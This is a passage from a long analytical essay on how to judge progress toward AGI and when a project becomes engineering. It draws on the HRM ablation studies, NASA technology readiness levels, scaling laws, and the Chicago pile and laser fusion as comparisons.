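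The table suggests a test that a project could run much sooner. If the parts depend on one another, a new part should add more to a system that already has several than to one that has few. Suppose a basic system scores 1%, adding either a memory or a planner raises it to 2%, and adding both raises it to 4%. Together the parts add three points, although each adds only one by itself. A narrow program would easily beat all these scores, but the pattern would still be evidence of synergy if it held up over enough trials. A score of 3% with both parts would show no sign of synergy.

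The dependence may also be weaker than the example assumes. Brain damage that destroys language can leave mathematics intact, so losing one major ability doesn't halve all the others. This counts against Goertzel and Wigmore's suggestion that two-thirds of a human brain may not be much use. Tom Michael, a commenter who worked in neuropsychological assessment, said that injuries in many places can impair planning because it needs several mental processes at once, while some rare symptoms come from damage to one small area. Synergy may therefore be much stronger in running a long project than in recognizing a face.

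### Milestones without a fixed road

A group that included Goertzel tried to measure partial progress with a roadmap, which grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) presents the roadmap. It announces seven scenarios but describes six: learning arbitrary video games, attending preschool, working through a school reading curriculum, understanding stories and scenes, learning in a high-school classroom, and making coffee in a stranger's house.

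They also list 14 broad areas of human competence, such as memory, planning, social interaction and building things. Each scenario would have tasks covering all 14. They put the areas in no particular order because a fixed order would favor one group's theory. Some researchers begin with perception and movement, and others with language and logic.

Adams and colleagues would accept a claim of interesting progress for a system that did well, in several scenarios, on tasks covering 25% of the competence areas. At 50% they would accept a claim of very substantial progress, and at 90% a claim to be "almost there". They add that this is a qualitative judgment, not a rigorous measure of the distance left.

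That caution is necessary because the percentage weights every area equally. If the missing 10% is something like forming lasting memories, its absence may hold back everything else, or adding it may require a discovery nobody knows how to make. Under the halving rule, a system with nine of its ten parts performs at only half the human level.

Adams and colleagues knew of another weakness, which they called the "big switch statement". A developer could write a separate narrow program for each task and add a switch that picks the right one. They address this partly by requiring that a system take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it, a condition adapted from earlier work by John Laird and Robert Wray. IBM's Watson fails this requirement because, by their account, moving it from quiz questions to insurance would have taken substantial reprogramming, which they compare to performing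 brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

The roadmap also lets researchers avoid problems they aren't ready to solve. In the classroom scenario, hidden staff may see and hear for the system, so that researchers can work on learning and social understanding before cameras and speech recognition improve. This is sensible for research, but a pass with hidden helpers doesn't show whether the system could pass without them. Adams and colleagues also repeat Laird and Wray's warning about an engineering form of the first-step fallacy: a design that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the others without losing what it already has.

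### Six questions for a partial result

A partial result should count as progress toward AGI when there is some reason to think its success will carry over to the remaining problems. The six questions below are meant to identify such reasons. I combined them from sources that proposed or used them separately.

| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Is the capability new? | Synthesis; it follows from what a progress claim means |
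| Do simpler methods with equal resources fail to match it? | Common research practice; ARC Prize used a version of it |
| Does the gain disappear when someone removes the proposed component? | Common research practice, known as ablation |
| Does it transfer to new tasks without being rebuilt? | Adams and colleagues, adapting Laird and Wray |
| Does it keep improving as people extend it? | Synthesis, prompted by Laird and Wray's warning |
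| Did the theory behind it predict the result? | The philosopher Imre Lakatos |

Lakatos studied how to judge a line of research that is still unfinished, as AGI research is. He thought a single failure should rarely end a research programme, since its supporters can usually adjust some secondary assumption and keep the central idea. He called a programme *progressive* if its adjusted versions predict surprising facts and some of the predictions come true, and *degenerating* if they only explain results after other people have found them. One of his examples was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared after Halley's death, about when he had said it would.

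An impressive demonstration from an AGI project is much better evidence of progress if the developers wrote down beforehand what their design would do and what rival designs would fail to do. Otherwise they can build many systems, show the one that worked and find a theory to fit it.

Comparing a project based on synergy with simpler methods can be unfair, since its partial systems are expected to lose. The project can reasonably skip that comparison if it shows its parts helping one another, as in the memory and planner example. It should still include ablation tests, because removing one part should do even more damage than usual if the parts depend strongly on one another.

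### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, researchers at Sapient Intelligence, a small company in Singapore, announced a result that seemed to pass most of these tests. Their paper, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), described a network with 27 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a commercial language model has. They reported that it solved 40.3% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training on about 1,000 examples, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They presented it as a potentially "transformative" step toward general-purpose reasoning.

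The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is inspired by the brain, where some regions work faster than others. It has a fast module for detailed calculation and a slow module for planning. The fast module updates its internal state several times, then the slow module updates once, and the cycle repeats. An outer loop repeats this whole process, starting each pass from the internal state the last one reached, so the model can improve its answer up to 16 times. Training corrects the model after every pass.

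Wang and colleagues' model scored more than twice as high as an ordinary network, and they credited the hierarchy and a mechanism for deciding when to stop. But they had changed both at once, so the comparison couldn't show which part mattered.

In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported the missing experiments. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the 32% impressive for such a small model but didn't consider the 2% meaningful progress. Its researchers then replaced the two-speed hierarchy with a standard transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with the same number of parameters. Without any special tuning, the transformer scored within about five points of HRM. The hierarchy may not explain even that small gap, because HRM used more computation.

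The outer loop made far more difference. A single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from training with refinement. A model trained that way scored over 15 points higher even when it had only one pass to answer.

Later work has mostly confirmed this. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built a simpler model with one small network instead of two. For the ARC puzzles, it has about a quarter as many parameters as HRM. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40% and 5% for HRM. It also solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55% for HRM. When she gave her model two separate networks, its Sudoku score fell to 82%. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, also found that networks with a single repeatedly updated state did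 about as well as HRM on Sudoku.

Wang and colleagues claimed nearly perfect Sudoku results from 1,000 examples, but their analysis experiments, including the one that showed near-perfect accuracy, used about 3.8 million training puzzles. The 55% achieved with 1,000 examples still has some value, since an ordinary transformer of the same size solved almost none of the puzzles, but it is a much smaller achievement than the one they claimed.

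HRM does worst on transfer. When ARC Prize trained it only on the example pairs from the 400 puzzles it would have to solve, leaving out 560 other puzzles, its score fell from 41% to 31%. So it had learned most of what it needed from the test puzzles' own examples. This wasn't cheating, since the answers stayed hidden. But the model identifies each puzzle by a label from its training, and it can't attempt a puzzle with a new label without retraining. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an HRM trained on ordinary nine-by-nine Sudoku solved about 64% of those puzzles but none of the easier four-by-four ones. Ren and Liu found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) that HRM could fail even a Sudoku with only one empty cell.

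The brain theory also has little support as a prediction. In Wang and colleagues' trained model, the slow module's activity was about three times as varied as the fast module's. The corresponding ratio in mouse brains, by the same measure, is about 2.25. An untrained model showed no such difference. The result is intriguing, but they found it by analyzing a model they had already built, and they say the evidence is only correlational. If the hierarchy explained HRM's success, a model without it should have done worse, but Jolicoeur-Martineau's did better. In her much simpler explanation, one of the two internal states holds the current answer and the other holds working notes.

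HRM was progress, but not the kind its makers announced. Training a small network to improve its own answers works surprisingly well on puzzles. Its benefit held up in ablations, and it has led to better models. The method was not entirely new, since ARC Prize notes a similar loop in the older Universal Transformer. Chollet and colleagues nevertheless called refinement loops of various kinds the defining theme of work on ARC in 2025. None of this is much evidence that hierarchical modules bring AGI nearer, which people might still believe if nobody had run the ablations.

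### Cyc and OpenCog

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project began in 1984 with a theory close to one Papert had defended. Papert thought intelligence came from a great deal of knowledge and from operations on it, so an intelligent system would have to be large, and the main obstacles would be getting enough money and people. Lenat's team set out to enter the knowledge by hand, as everyday facts and rules that a computer could reason with, such as that people stay dead once they die.

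Cyc did something new, and an ablation would be easy, because anyone could remove a body of facts and see which questions Cyc could no longer answer. It transferred poorly, since people usually had to enter more knowledge before it could handle a new subject. Lenat expected Cyc to learn mainly by reading once it knew enough, and he hoped to reach that point in the 1990s. This was a bold prediction of the kind Lakatos wanted, and it failed, as people went on entering knowledge by hand long afterwards. The number of facts in the system measured effort, and it would have grown in much the same way whether or not the theory was true.

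OpenCog is harder to judge because its theory predicts that partial systems will be weak. The most important evidence would therefore be the jump Goertzel predicted, but no published test seems to have shown one in OpenCog in the fifteen years since. This counts somewhat against the project, though how much depends on how many of the parts its developers were able to fund and build. In Papert's classification, the barrier may have been money or people rather than theory. An experiment showing that OpenCog's parts help one another more as their number grows would be more useful than another description of the full design.

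### Large language models

Language models have a far stronger claim to count as progress, because a single model can attempt many kinds of task. They also meet Adams and colleagues' requirement much better than Watson did, because a user can give them a new task by describing it.

The comparison with simpler methods is less clear, because nobody has spent similar sums on a rival approach. Money and computing power may explain part of the success credited to the method. Comparisons on a single test can also mislead in the way Goertzel and Wigmore feared. In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau's tiny model beat several large language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two tests made of ARC puzzles, though it had less than 0.01% as many adjustable numbers. Nine months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both tests. The narrow program's lead in 2025 was weak evidence of which approach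 had more room to improve.

Ablation is useful for measuring how much particular features contribute. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra's performance dropped far more without OpenAI's memory features than when it kept them but did no extra reasoning. The more important ablation would be to retrain Astra without any material resembling the games, but no outsider can do that.

Without that experiment, the scores are also limited evidence of transfer. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that leading models could still reason only in areas their training had covered. Astra's later success on hidden games is uncertain evidence against that claim.

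ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, which looks rather like the jump Goertzel predicted for tests of unannounced tasks. Part of the rise comes from the squared scoring, under which halving the number of actions can quadruple a score. Even if the jump is real, it doesn't support the theory of cognitive synergy much, because it happened in a system that wasn't built from Goertzel's list of interacting parts.

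Supporters of language models expected that larger models trained on more text would keep getting better, and they used *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to earlier models, to forecast how much. Gary Marcus told the Royal Society in October 2025 that these laws were only observed trends, like Moore's law of computer chips, and that they had begun to fail. He had correctly predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint people. The gains since then are hard to reconcile with a general slowdown, though they may come more from new training methods and memory features than from size. Marcus had also warned since 1998 that such networks would struggle outside what they were trained on, and some of their failures still fit that warning.

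Research on language models has so far been progressive by Lakatos's standard, because its supporters predicted broad improvement and it happened. But they were vague about which abilities would improve, and long-term memory storage did not improve between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

A result on memory would be the best evidence of whether the remaining steps are of the same kind as the earlier ones. If developers enabled a current model to learn a skill over several months without losing its existing abilities, Laird and Wray's warning would apply much less to language models. If lasting memory needed an entirely different design, the gains of recent years would still be valuable, but less of what produced them would carry over to AGI.

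## What separates an engineering project from speculative research

Developers might be able to give language models lasting memory by extending their current methods, in which case they could reasonably estimate when they will finish. But they might need an idea that nobody has had yet, and then any date would be a guess about when somebody will have it.

A project has reached its engineering phase when its builders can justify dates for the remaining work. That work may still be enormous, but they can say what they expect to be doing in the third year.

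### The nine readiness levels

NASA has to decide whether a new technology is ready before designing a spacecraft around it. It uses a scale of nine technology readiness levels (TRLs), which *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) explains with examples.

| Level | What the developers have done | Example from Mankins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles | Measuring how a new fiber's strength changes with temperature |
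| 2 | Thought of an application | Proposing telescope sensors made from a new superconductor |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function works | Producing, in a laboratory, the form of hydrogen that a new rocket fuel depends on |
| 4 | Made the basic parts work together in a laboratory | Testing a flight-control method with real gyroscopes and simulated inputs |
| 5 | Tested the parts in realistic conditions | Putting a solar panel made of a new material in a vacuum chamber |
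| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype in realistic conditions | Flying a small version of a new radiator on the Space Shuttle |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype, at or near full scale, in space | The Mars Pathfinder rover, as a trial for later rovers |
| 8 | Finished the actual system and qualified it by testing | Loading and testing a new control program on the Hubble telescope |
| 9 | Used the system successfully on a mission | Fixing the last small faults found after launch |

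A project moves up a level when it passes a harder test, usually with a more complete system in more realistic surroundings. A peer-reviewed publication is enough to complete TRL 1, according to *Technology Readiness Level Definitions* (2018). TRL 3 requires laboratory experiments that confirm the developers' analysis. By TRL 6, laboratory tests may no longer be enough. For example, developers of the liquid droplet radiator in the table have to test it in space because whether it works depends on weightlessness, vacuum and heat acting together.

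The scale has no official line between research and engineering. NASA says its aeronautics work generally stops being fundamental research at TRL 3 or 4, though it has no firm rule. According to Mankins, a demonstration at TRL 7 is mainly meant to give engineers and managers confidence, and research matters less. Most of the shift from research to engineering therefore happens between those levels.

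The early technology readiness levels (TRLs) are cheap to reach. Mankins expected TRL 4 to cost several times as much as TRL 3, and TRL 5 several times as much as TRL 4, with TRL 8 typically costing the most. A project can therefore be halfway up the scale after spending only a small part of its budget.

A TRL also doesn't measure how difficult the remaining work will be. Of two projects at TRL 4, one might need a sturdier version of a part it already has, while the other needs a material nobody has made. Mankins (1998), in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty*, proposed a second scale to measure this expected difficulty.

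Starting to build with technologies less mature than recommended has delayed American government programs and raised their costs, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, which audits spending for the US Congress. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) found that leading companies avoid much of this trouble by maturing a technology before they put it into a product.

### One robot, three readiness levels

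An AI technology's readiness level (TRL) depends on how much people expect the technology to do. *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), a report for the European Commission, therefore rates each of twelve technologies at several levels of generality. Each level of generality includes everything in the one below it and adds harder tasks or more varied conditions. Each rating is the highest TRL that any company or research team had reached by 2020, and a panel of specialists checked the results.

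Home cleaning robots show the difference most clearly. A robot that does one fixed job, such as vacuuming floors, rated TRL 9 because people could buy one in a shop. A robot that does a single job but handles varied objects, such as folding laundry, rated TRL 3, and one that does household chores in general rated TRL 1.

Robot vacuums succeeded partly because their designers avoided the hardest part of housework. A low, round machine that stays on the floor never has to pick up a vase and put it back. Excellent sales are therefore very little evidence that anyone can build a general-purpose household robot.

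Martínez-Plumed and colleagues think a steep drop in readiness from one level of generality to the next may indicate a need for fundamental research, while a gentler slope looks more promising. They considered the slope for self-driving cars fairly gentle. Cars that steer and brake under a driver's supervision rated 9, cars that drive themselves in limited conditions rated roughly 5 to 8, and cars that never need human attention rated 1 to 3. Driverless taxis have since gone into regular service in several cities, which fits their reading. But the slope depends on how the assessors divide the levels. Adding a level for a robot that picks up only socks would make the drop from vacuuming to laundry look less steep without any improvement in the robots.

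Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, apply the same idea to descriptions of AI projects. They judge a project against the scope it claims. If its evidence covers only a narrower task, the project gets the level that evidence supports for the broad claim. By the 2020 ratings, a company's project would get about level 1 if the company announced a general household robot but demonstrated only a vacuum cleaner.

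### Machine learning and the way back down

Unlike a pump, whose behavior engineers specify, a machine-learning system learns much of its behavior from data and may get worse when the data change. In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted the NASA scale for such systems, with levels from 0 to 9. Developers may use sample or artificial data at level 1 and a simulated environment at level 2, but by level 4 they need real data from the intended use. At level 5 the model becomes part of a larger application, and many projects stall as researchers hand it over to product teams. At level 9 developers must keep checking whether the incoming data or the system's performance has drifted.

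A panel reviews the work before it can move up a level. At level 0 the panel may be just the head of the research team, but later panels include engineers, product managers and users. The panel can send a component back to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a *switchback*. Developers of a project that uses cameras to record meteors were at level 8 when they found a promising way to learn from unlabeled recordings. They sent that feature back to level 7 for the next version and carried on with the rest of the system.

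A system's level is that of its least ready part. If a proposed general AI had nine abilities at level 9 and lasting memory at level 0, the system would be at level 0. This rule is harsh, but it is right for judging a claim that only engineering remains, because one missing discovery is enough to stop the project.

Lavin and colleagues support their method mainly with accounts of projects that used it. These accounts make the method look sensible, but they can't show how the same projects would have gone without it.

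A high TRL can also hide problems specific to AI. Vasquez and colleagues describe research in which defense experts called the ordinary TRL scale ineffective for AI. The researchers proposed a stricter scale with minimum standards for areas such as data, governance and justified confidence in the system. Some commercial systems at TRL 9 scored only 1 on the stricter scale.

### Six signs of the engineering phase

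A readiness level records the hardest test a project has passed. Someone who claims that only engineering remains also needs evidence about the remaining work. The following signs cover both past tests and remaining work.

| Sign | Evidence to ask for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Builders have shown the working principle | A demonstration of the critical function | Mankins's TRL 3 |
| Small trials predict large ones | Forecasts from small versions, made before anyone built the large one | Synthesis, prompted by the scaled-down radiator at TRL 6 |
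| Builders can list the remaining problems, with a known method for each | A list that outsiders can check, with past uses of each method | Synthesis, prompted by Mankins's measure of difficulty |
| Independent groups reproduce the result | Success by people with no stake in the original project | Synthesis, from common scientific practice |
| Cost and schedule forecasts hold | Old forecasts set beside what happened | Synthesis, prompted by GAO's findings on immature technology |
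| Builders can trace and fix failures without new science | A record of faults, causes and repairs | Synthesis, prompted by Lavin and colleagues' switchbacks |

These questions differ from those for judging a partial result, because a result can be real progress even if no one knows what the next step is.

The list of remaining problems is probably the most important sign, since most of the others concern work already done, but it is also the easiest to fake. "Give the system better memory" just names a problem, and "try a new training objective" is an idea for solving it, but a method is known only if someone has used it successfully on a problem similar enough that it will probably work again. Even a good list may omit a problem that nobody has noticed, so the accuracy of the builders' past forecasts matters too. If their last three lists each left out something serious, the new one probably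 does as well.

### What scaling laws can predict

The scaling laws for language models are one very good example in AI development of small trials predicting a large one. They usually forecast a model's error at predicting the next piece of a text. Some of that error is unavoidable because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word, and the rest is called *reducible error*.

Suppose reducible error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. A thousandfold increase in C would leave 1000^(−0.05), or about 71%, of that error. Halving it would take about a millionfold increase.

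The exponent makes a large difference. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported an exponent of about 0.05, but they applied it to the whole error. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated out the unavoidable error. Their results imply an exponent of about 0.15 for the avoidable error, so a thousandfold increase in compute would leave about 35% of it.

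OpenAI used this kind of curve to predict GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the prediction as accurate, so OpenAI was doing engineering with respect to that one quantity.

Next-word error doesn't directly measure the abilities people want. It is an average over an enormous amount of text, so a model can lower it by learning more place names without getting any better at planning. Even when an ability does depend on this error, a small improvement in the error may have a large effect on the ability. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 0.5% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish 22%. A small mistake in forecasting the rate per step can therefore cause a large mistake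 in forecasting how many jobs the model will finish. A forecaster who expected 95% per step instead of 97% would have predicted 8% instead of 22%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because they are scored all-or-nothing. With a smoother score, the improvement often looks gradual. This helps researchers see progress early, but someone who needs the whole job done still has to predict the all-or-nothing result.

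OpenAI also tried to predict an ability directly. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company used models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power to forecast how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Most of the forecasts were good, but they left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On a different test, in which models judge whether a bet was worth making regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

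Work published in 2025 gave mixed results on whether model performance can be predicted. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets a reward for correct answers. They successfully predicted the performance of a run that used 100,000 hours of processor time, but only on new problems of the same kind that the model was practicing.

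In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated tasks on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or knowledge each one demands. By comparing these demands with a model's abilities, they could predict fairly well whether the model would succeed at a task it had not yet tried. This helps people decide where to use an existing model, but it doesn't forecast what the next one will be able to do.

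Evidence from 2026 supports similar caution. A model passed the Forecasting Research Institute's programming forecast years early, and Fithian's work on time horizons suggests that a trend fitted to an easy range of task lengths may not continue into a hard one.

Forecasting an ability is hardest when no model has it at all. If ten models of increasing size all score zero at storing long-term memories, the scores contain no trend to extend. The eleventh might also score zero, or a new design might succeed at once.

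### Five problems and one deadline

Suppose a project has five problems left, and each has a 70% chance of being solved on schedule. If the problems are independent, the chance of solving all five on schedule is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A manager who gave the whole project a 70% chance of finishing on time would be far too optimistic. For a 90% chance of solving all five on schedule, each one would need a chance of about 98%.

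The same project has a 53% chance of solving at least four of the five problems. It is therefore more likely than not to be able to report truthfully that at most one remains, even though it will probably miss its deadline.

Real problems are rarely independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the project gets the staff and computers it needs. If it does, each problem has a 95% chance of being solved, and if it doesn't, each has a 45% chance. The average is still 70% per problem, but the chance of solving all five rises to 40%. If the five problems always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 70%. Solving one problem can also make another harder, for example if the best solution for memory makes a system less reliable.

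A project that misses its deadline may still succeed. If each unsolved problem has another 70% chance of being solved in a second period of the same length, the chance of having solved all five by the end rises to 62%. Using 70% again is reasonable when a known method just needs more time. If the first period ended with no idea of how to proceed, 70% was probably too optimistic and the second estimate should be lower.

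A well-funded project can improve its odds by trying several approaches at once. Three independent approaches, each with a one-in-three chance of success, give a 70% chance of solving a problem, and five give 87%. If a project must solve five such problems, using five approaches on each instead of three raises its chance of solving them all from 17% to 49%. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, developed several ways of enriching uranium at the same time for a similar reason. This is a strong argument that money can make even uncertain research easier to schedule, but extra approaches add very little if they all depend on the same missing idea.

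### A pile of graphite and a very large laser

The Manhattan Project also built the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Whether the reaction keeps going depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to in a pile so large that none escape. The reaction dies out in a pile of any size if *k* is below 1, but a big enough pile will sustain it if *k* is above 1, because a bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface. In the simplest theory, the radius needed is proportional to 1/√(k − 1), so raising *k* from 1.02 to 1.08 halves it.

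The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues could measure *k* without a working reactor. They placed a source of neutrons in a much smaller pile and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with distance. In 1941 they got about 0.87, which meant that no pile of those materials would work, however large. In 1942, with purer graphite and uranium, they got a value above 1. While building the full pile in Chicago, they took new measurements and predicted it would reach critical size at about the 57th layer. They stopped there, and on December 2, 1942, the reaction sustained itself.

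Laser fusion has been much harder to predict. The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams to crush a tiny capsule of hydrogen until its atoms fuse. Its scientists had planned to achieve ignition by 2012, but the fuel did not release more energy than the lasers delivered until December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. That was a gain of about 1.5, but the lasers had used around 300 megajoules of electricity. By April 2025 the best gain was just over 4.

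A laser fusion power plant would need a gain above 25 to have any electricity to sell, assuming its lasers turned 10% of their electricity into light and its turbines turned 40% of the heat into electricity. It would also have to fire several times a second, use very cheap capsules, and protect its walls for years. Engineers can list these problems, but nobody has shown that they can solve them all together at an affordable price.

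| Sign | Chicago pile and its successors | Laser fusion power |
|---|---|---|
| Working principle | Shown in 1942 | Energy gain from the fuel shown in 2022, but no net electricity |
| Small trials predict large ones | Yes, for critical size | Poorly, since ignition came ten years late |
| Problems listed, with known methods | Mostly | Listed, but several lack a proven method |
| Independent reproduction | Not until 1945, partly because of wartime secrecy | None by 2025 |
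| Forecasts hold | Yes, for critical size | No, for ignition |
| Failures fixed without new science | Mostly | Sometimes |

The comparison is a little unfair to fusion. The American government built the laser mainly for nuclear weapons research, and the Chicago pile produced only half a watt on its first run. No reactor supplied electricity to a public grid until 1954. But the pile's builders could already predict how a larger one would behave, and a reactor designed for 250 million watts started up at Hanford, in Washington State, in September 1944. The laser's designers have improved their results a great deal since 2022, but a fusion power plant still requires several inventions.

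### Falling back into research

Hanford also supports anyone who doubts that research and engineering can be separated. The reactor began losing power within hours of reaching a significant level, and the reaction soon stopped. Physicists worked out within days that the reactor was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons far more strongly than they had known. Engineers at DuPont, which built the plant, had left room for extra uranium, and filling those spaces solved the problem.

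Hanford still seems to count as an engineering project under the sixth sign, even though part of that repair was a scientific discovery. The physicists had to learn a new fact about xenon, but they could use existing theory to work out what kind of fact to look for and how much extra uranium would make up for it. "Without new science" should therefore mean that the builders can repair a failure without discovering a new principle, even if they have to measure something for the first time.

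Engineering also doesn't require a complete theory. Engineers built and improved steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics. They could do so because experience with one engine was a fairly good guide to the next. AI developers might likewise reach the engineering phase without understanding why neural networks work so well, provided they could reliably predict the abilities they were trying to build.

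Well-run projects normally move between speculative research and engineering. NASA's aeronautics staff pass knowledge to industry at every technology readiness level (TRL), so there is no single handover. If a rocket at TRL 9 gets a new engine, Mankins would move the engine back to whatever level its own evidence supports. Lavin and colleagues regard switchbacks, or returns to an earlier level, as a natural part of complex projects and warn that trying to eliminate them may stifle important innovations.

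The distinction is still useful despite this objection, which is a good reason to rate each component separately and to date the ratings. How far a component falls matters more than whether it falls. A component that falls from level 9 to level 7 usually needs more testing, and the project's managers can often estimate how long that will take. If an essential component falls from level 4 to level 0, the managers no longer have a working principle for it, and they should withdraw any completion date that depended on that component until they find a working principle.

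## Whether today's AGI projects have become engineering

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". If he was right, no essential part of the work still depended on a discovery. The six signs of the engineering phase are a way to check his claim.

The grades below are for the leading laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their closest rivals) in early December 2026. They cover only the goal of building AGI, not work such as making a chatbot cheaper to run, which is plainly engineering.

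| Sign | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Builders have shown the working principle | Partly met | Models can learn a new task during a session but don't keep the skill afterwards |
| Small trials predict large ones | Partly met | Companies can forecast a model's prediction error, but not which abilities will come with it |
| Builders can list the remaining problems, with a known method for each | Not met | Leading researchers disagree about what is missing, and continual learning has no proven method |
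| Independent groups reproduce the result | Met for present models | Several companies have built systems of similar ability |
| Cost and schedule forecasts hold | Partly met | OpenAI says it hit one research target on time, but it set the target and judged the result |
| Builders can trace and fix failures without new science | Partly met | Companies can contain many failures, but they lack reliable ways to monitor more capable models |

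Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which has published more detail about its internal work than its rivals have. Its figures are self-reported.

### A principle that works, up to a point

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the working principle of modern AI in November 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he thinks modern AI draws mostly on one simple process, training a very large program to predict text and code. Prompting, further training on examples and reinforcement learning then bring out what the program can do.

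The principle works well enough that a single model can draft legal documents and learn unfamiliar games. But AI researchers have no equivalent of *k* for AGI. The builders of the Chicago pile used that number to predict whether a larger pile would work. No measurement of today's models shows, for example, that a larger model would get better at a job over several months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares using current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

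### What a company can forecast about its next model

OpenAI tracks its models' prediction error using *log-perplexity*. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The logarithms are usually natural, which makes it easy to convert the published figures into a typical probability for the correct token.

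| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the correct token | Abilities OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

A rise from 37% to 47% accompanied the change from a chatbot to a system that could answer long-standing questions in mathematics. Pachocki said it had not been obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. So the company can predict the error fairly well without knowing what the model will be able to do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers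 often learn what a new model can do only after building it.

Pachocki acknowledged the measure's other weaknesses, which The Vanguard USA lists in *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). For instance, step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its log-perplexity, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. The figures also come from OpenAI's private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements.

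Other forecasters start from trends in what models can do. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year, or about three-quarters of the gap between those two models.

METR's time horizon has grown quickly too, but estimates of its growth vary. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it found a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project are about four months. These differences matter a great deal over a few years, so the table shows when a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours in spring 2026 would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

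| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | Late 2027 |
| Four months | 8-fold | Mid-2028 |
| Seven months | 3.3-fold | Spring 2030 |

People who study these trends closely have still been surprised. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative. But METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that its true horizon could have been well below or well above her forecast.

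### Why a steady trend need not end in AGI

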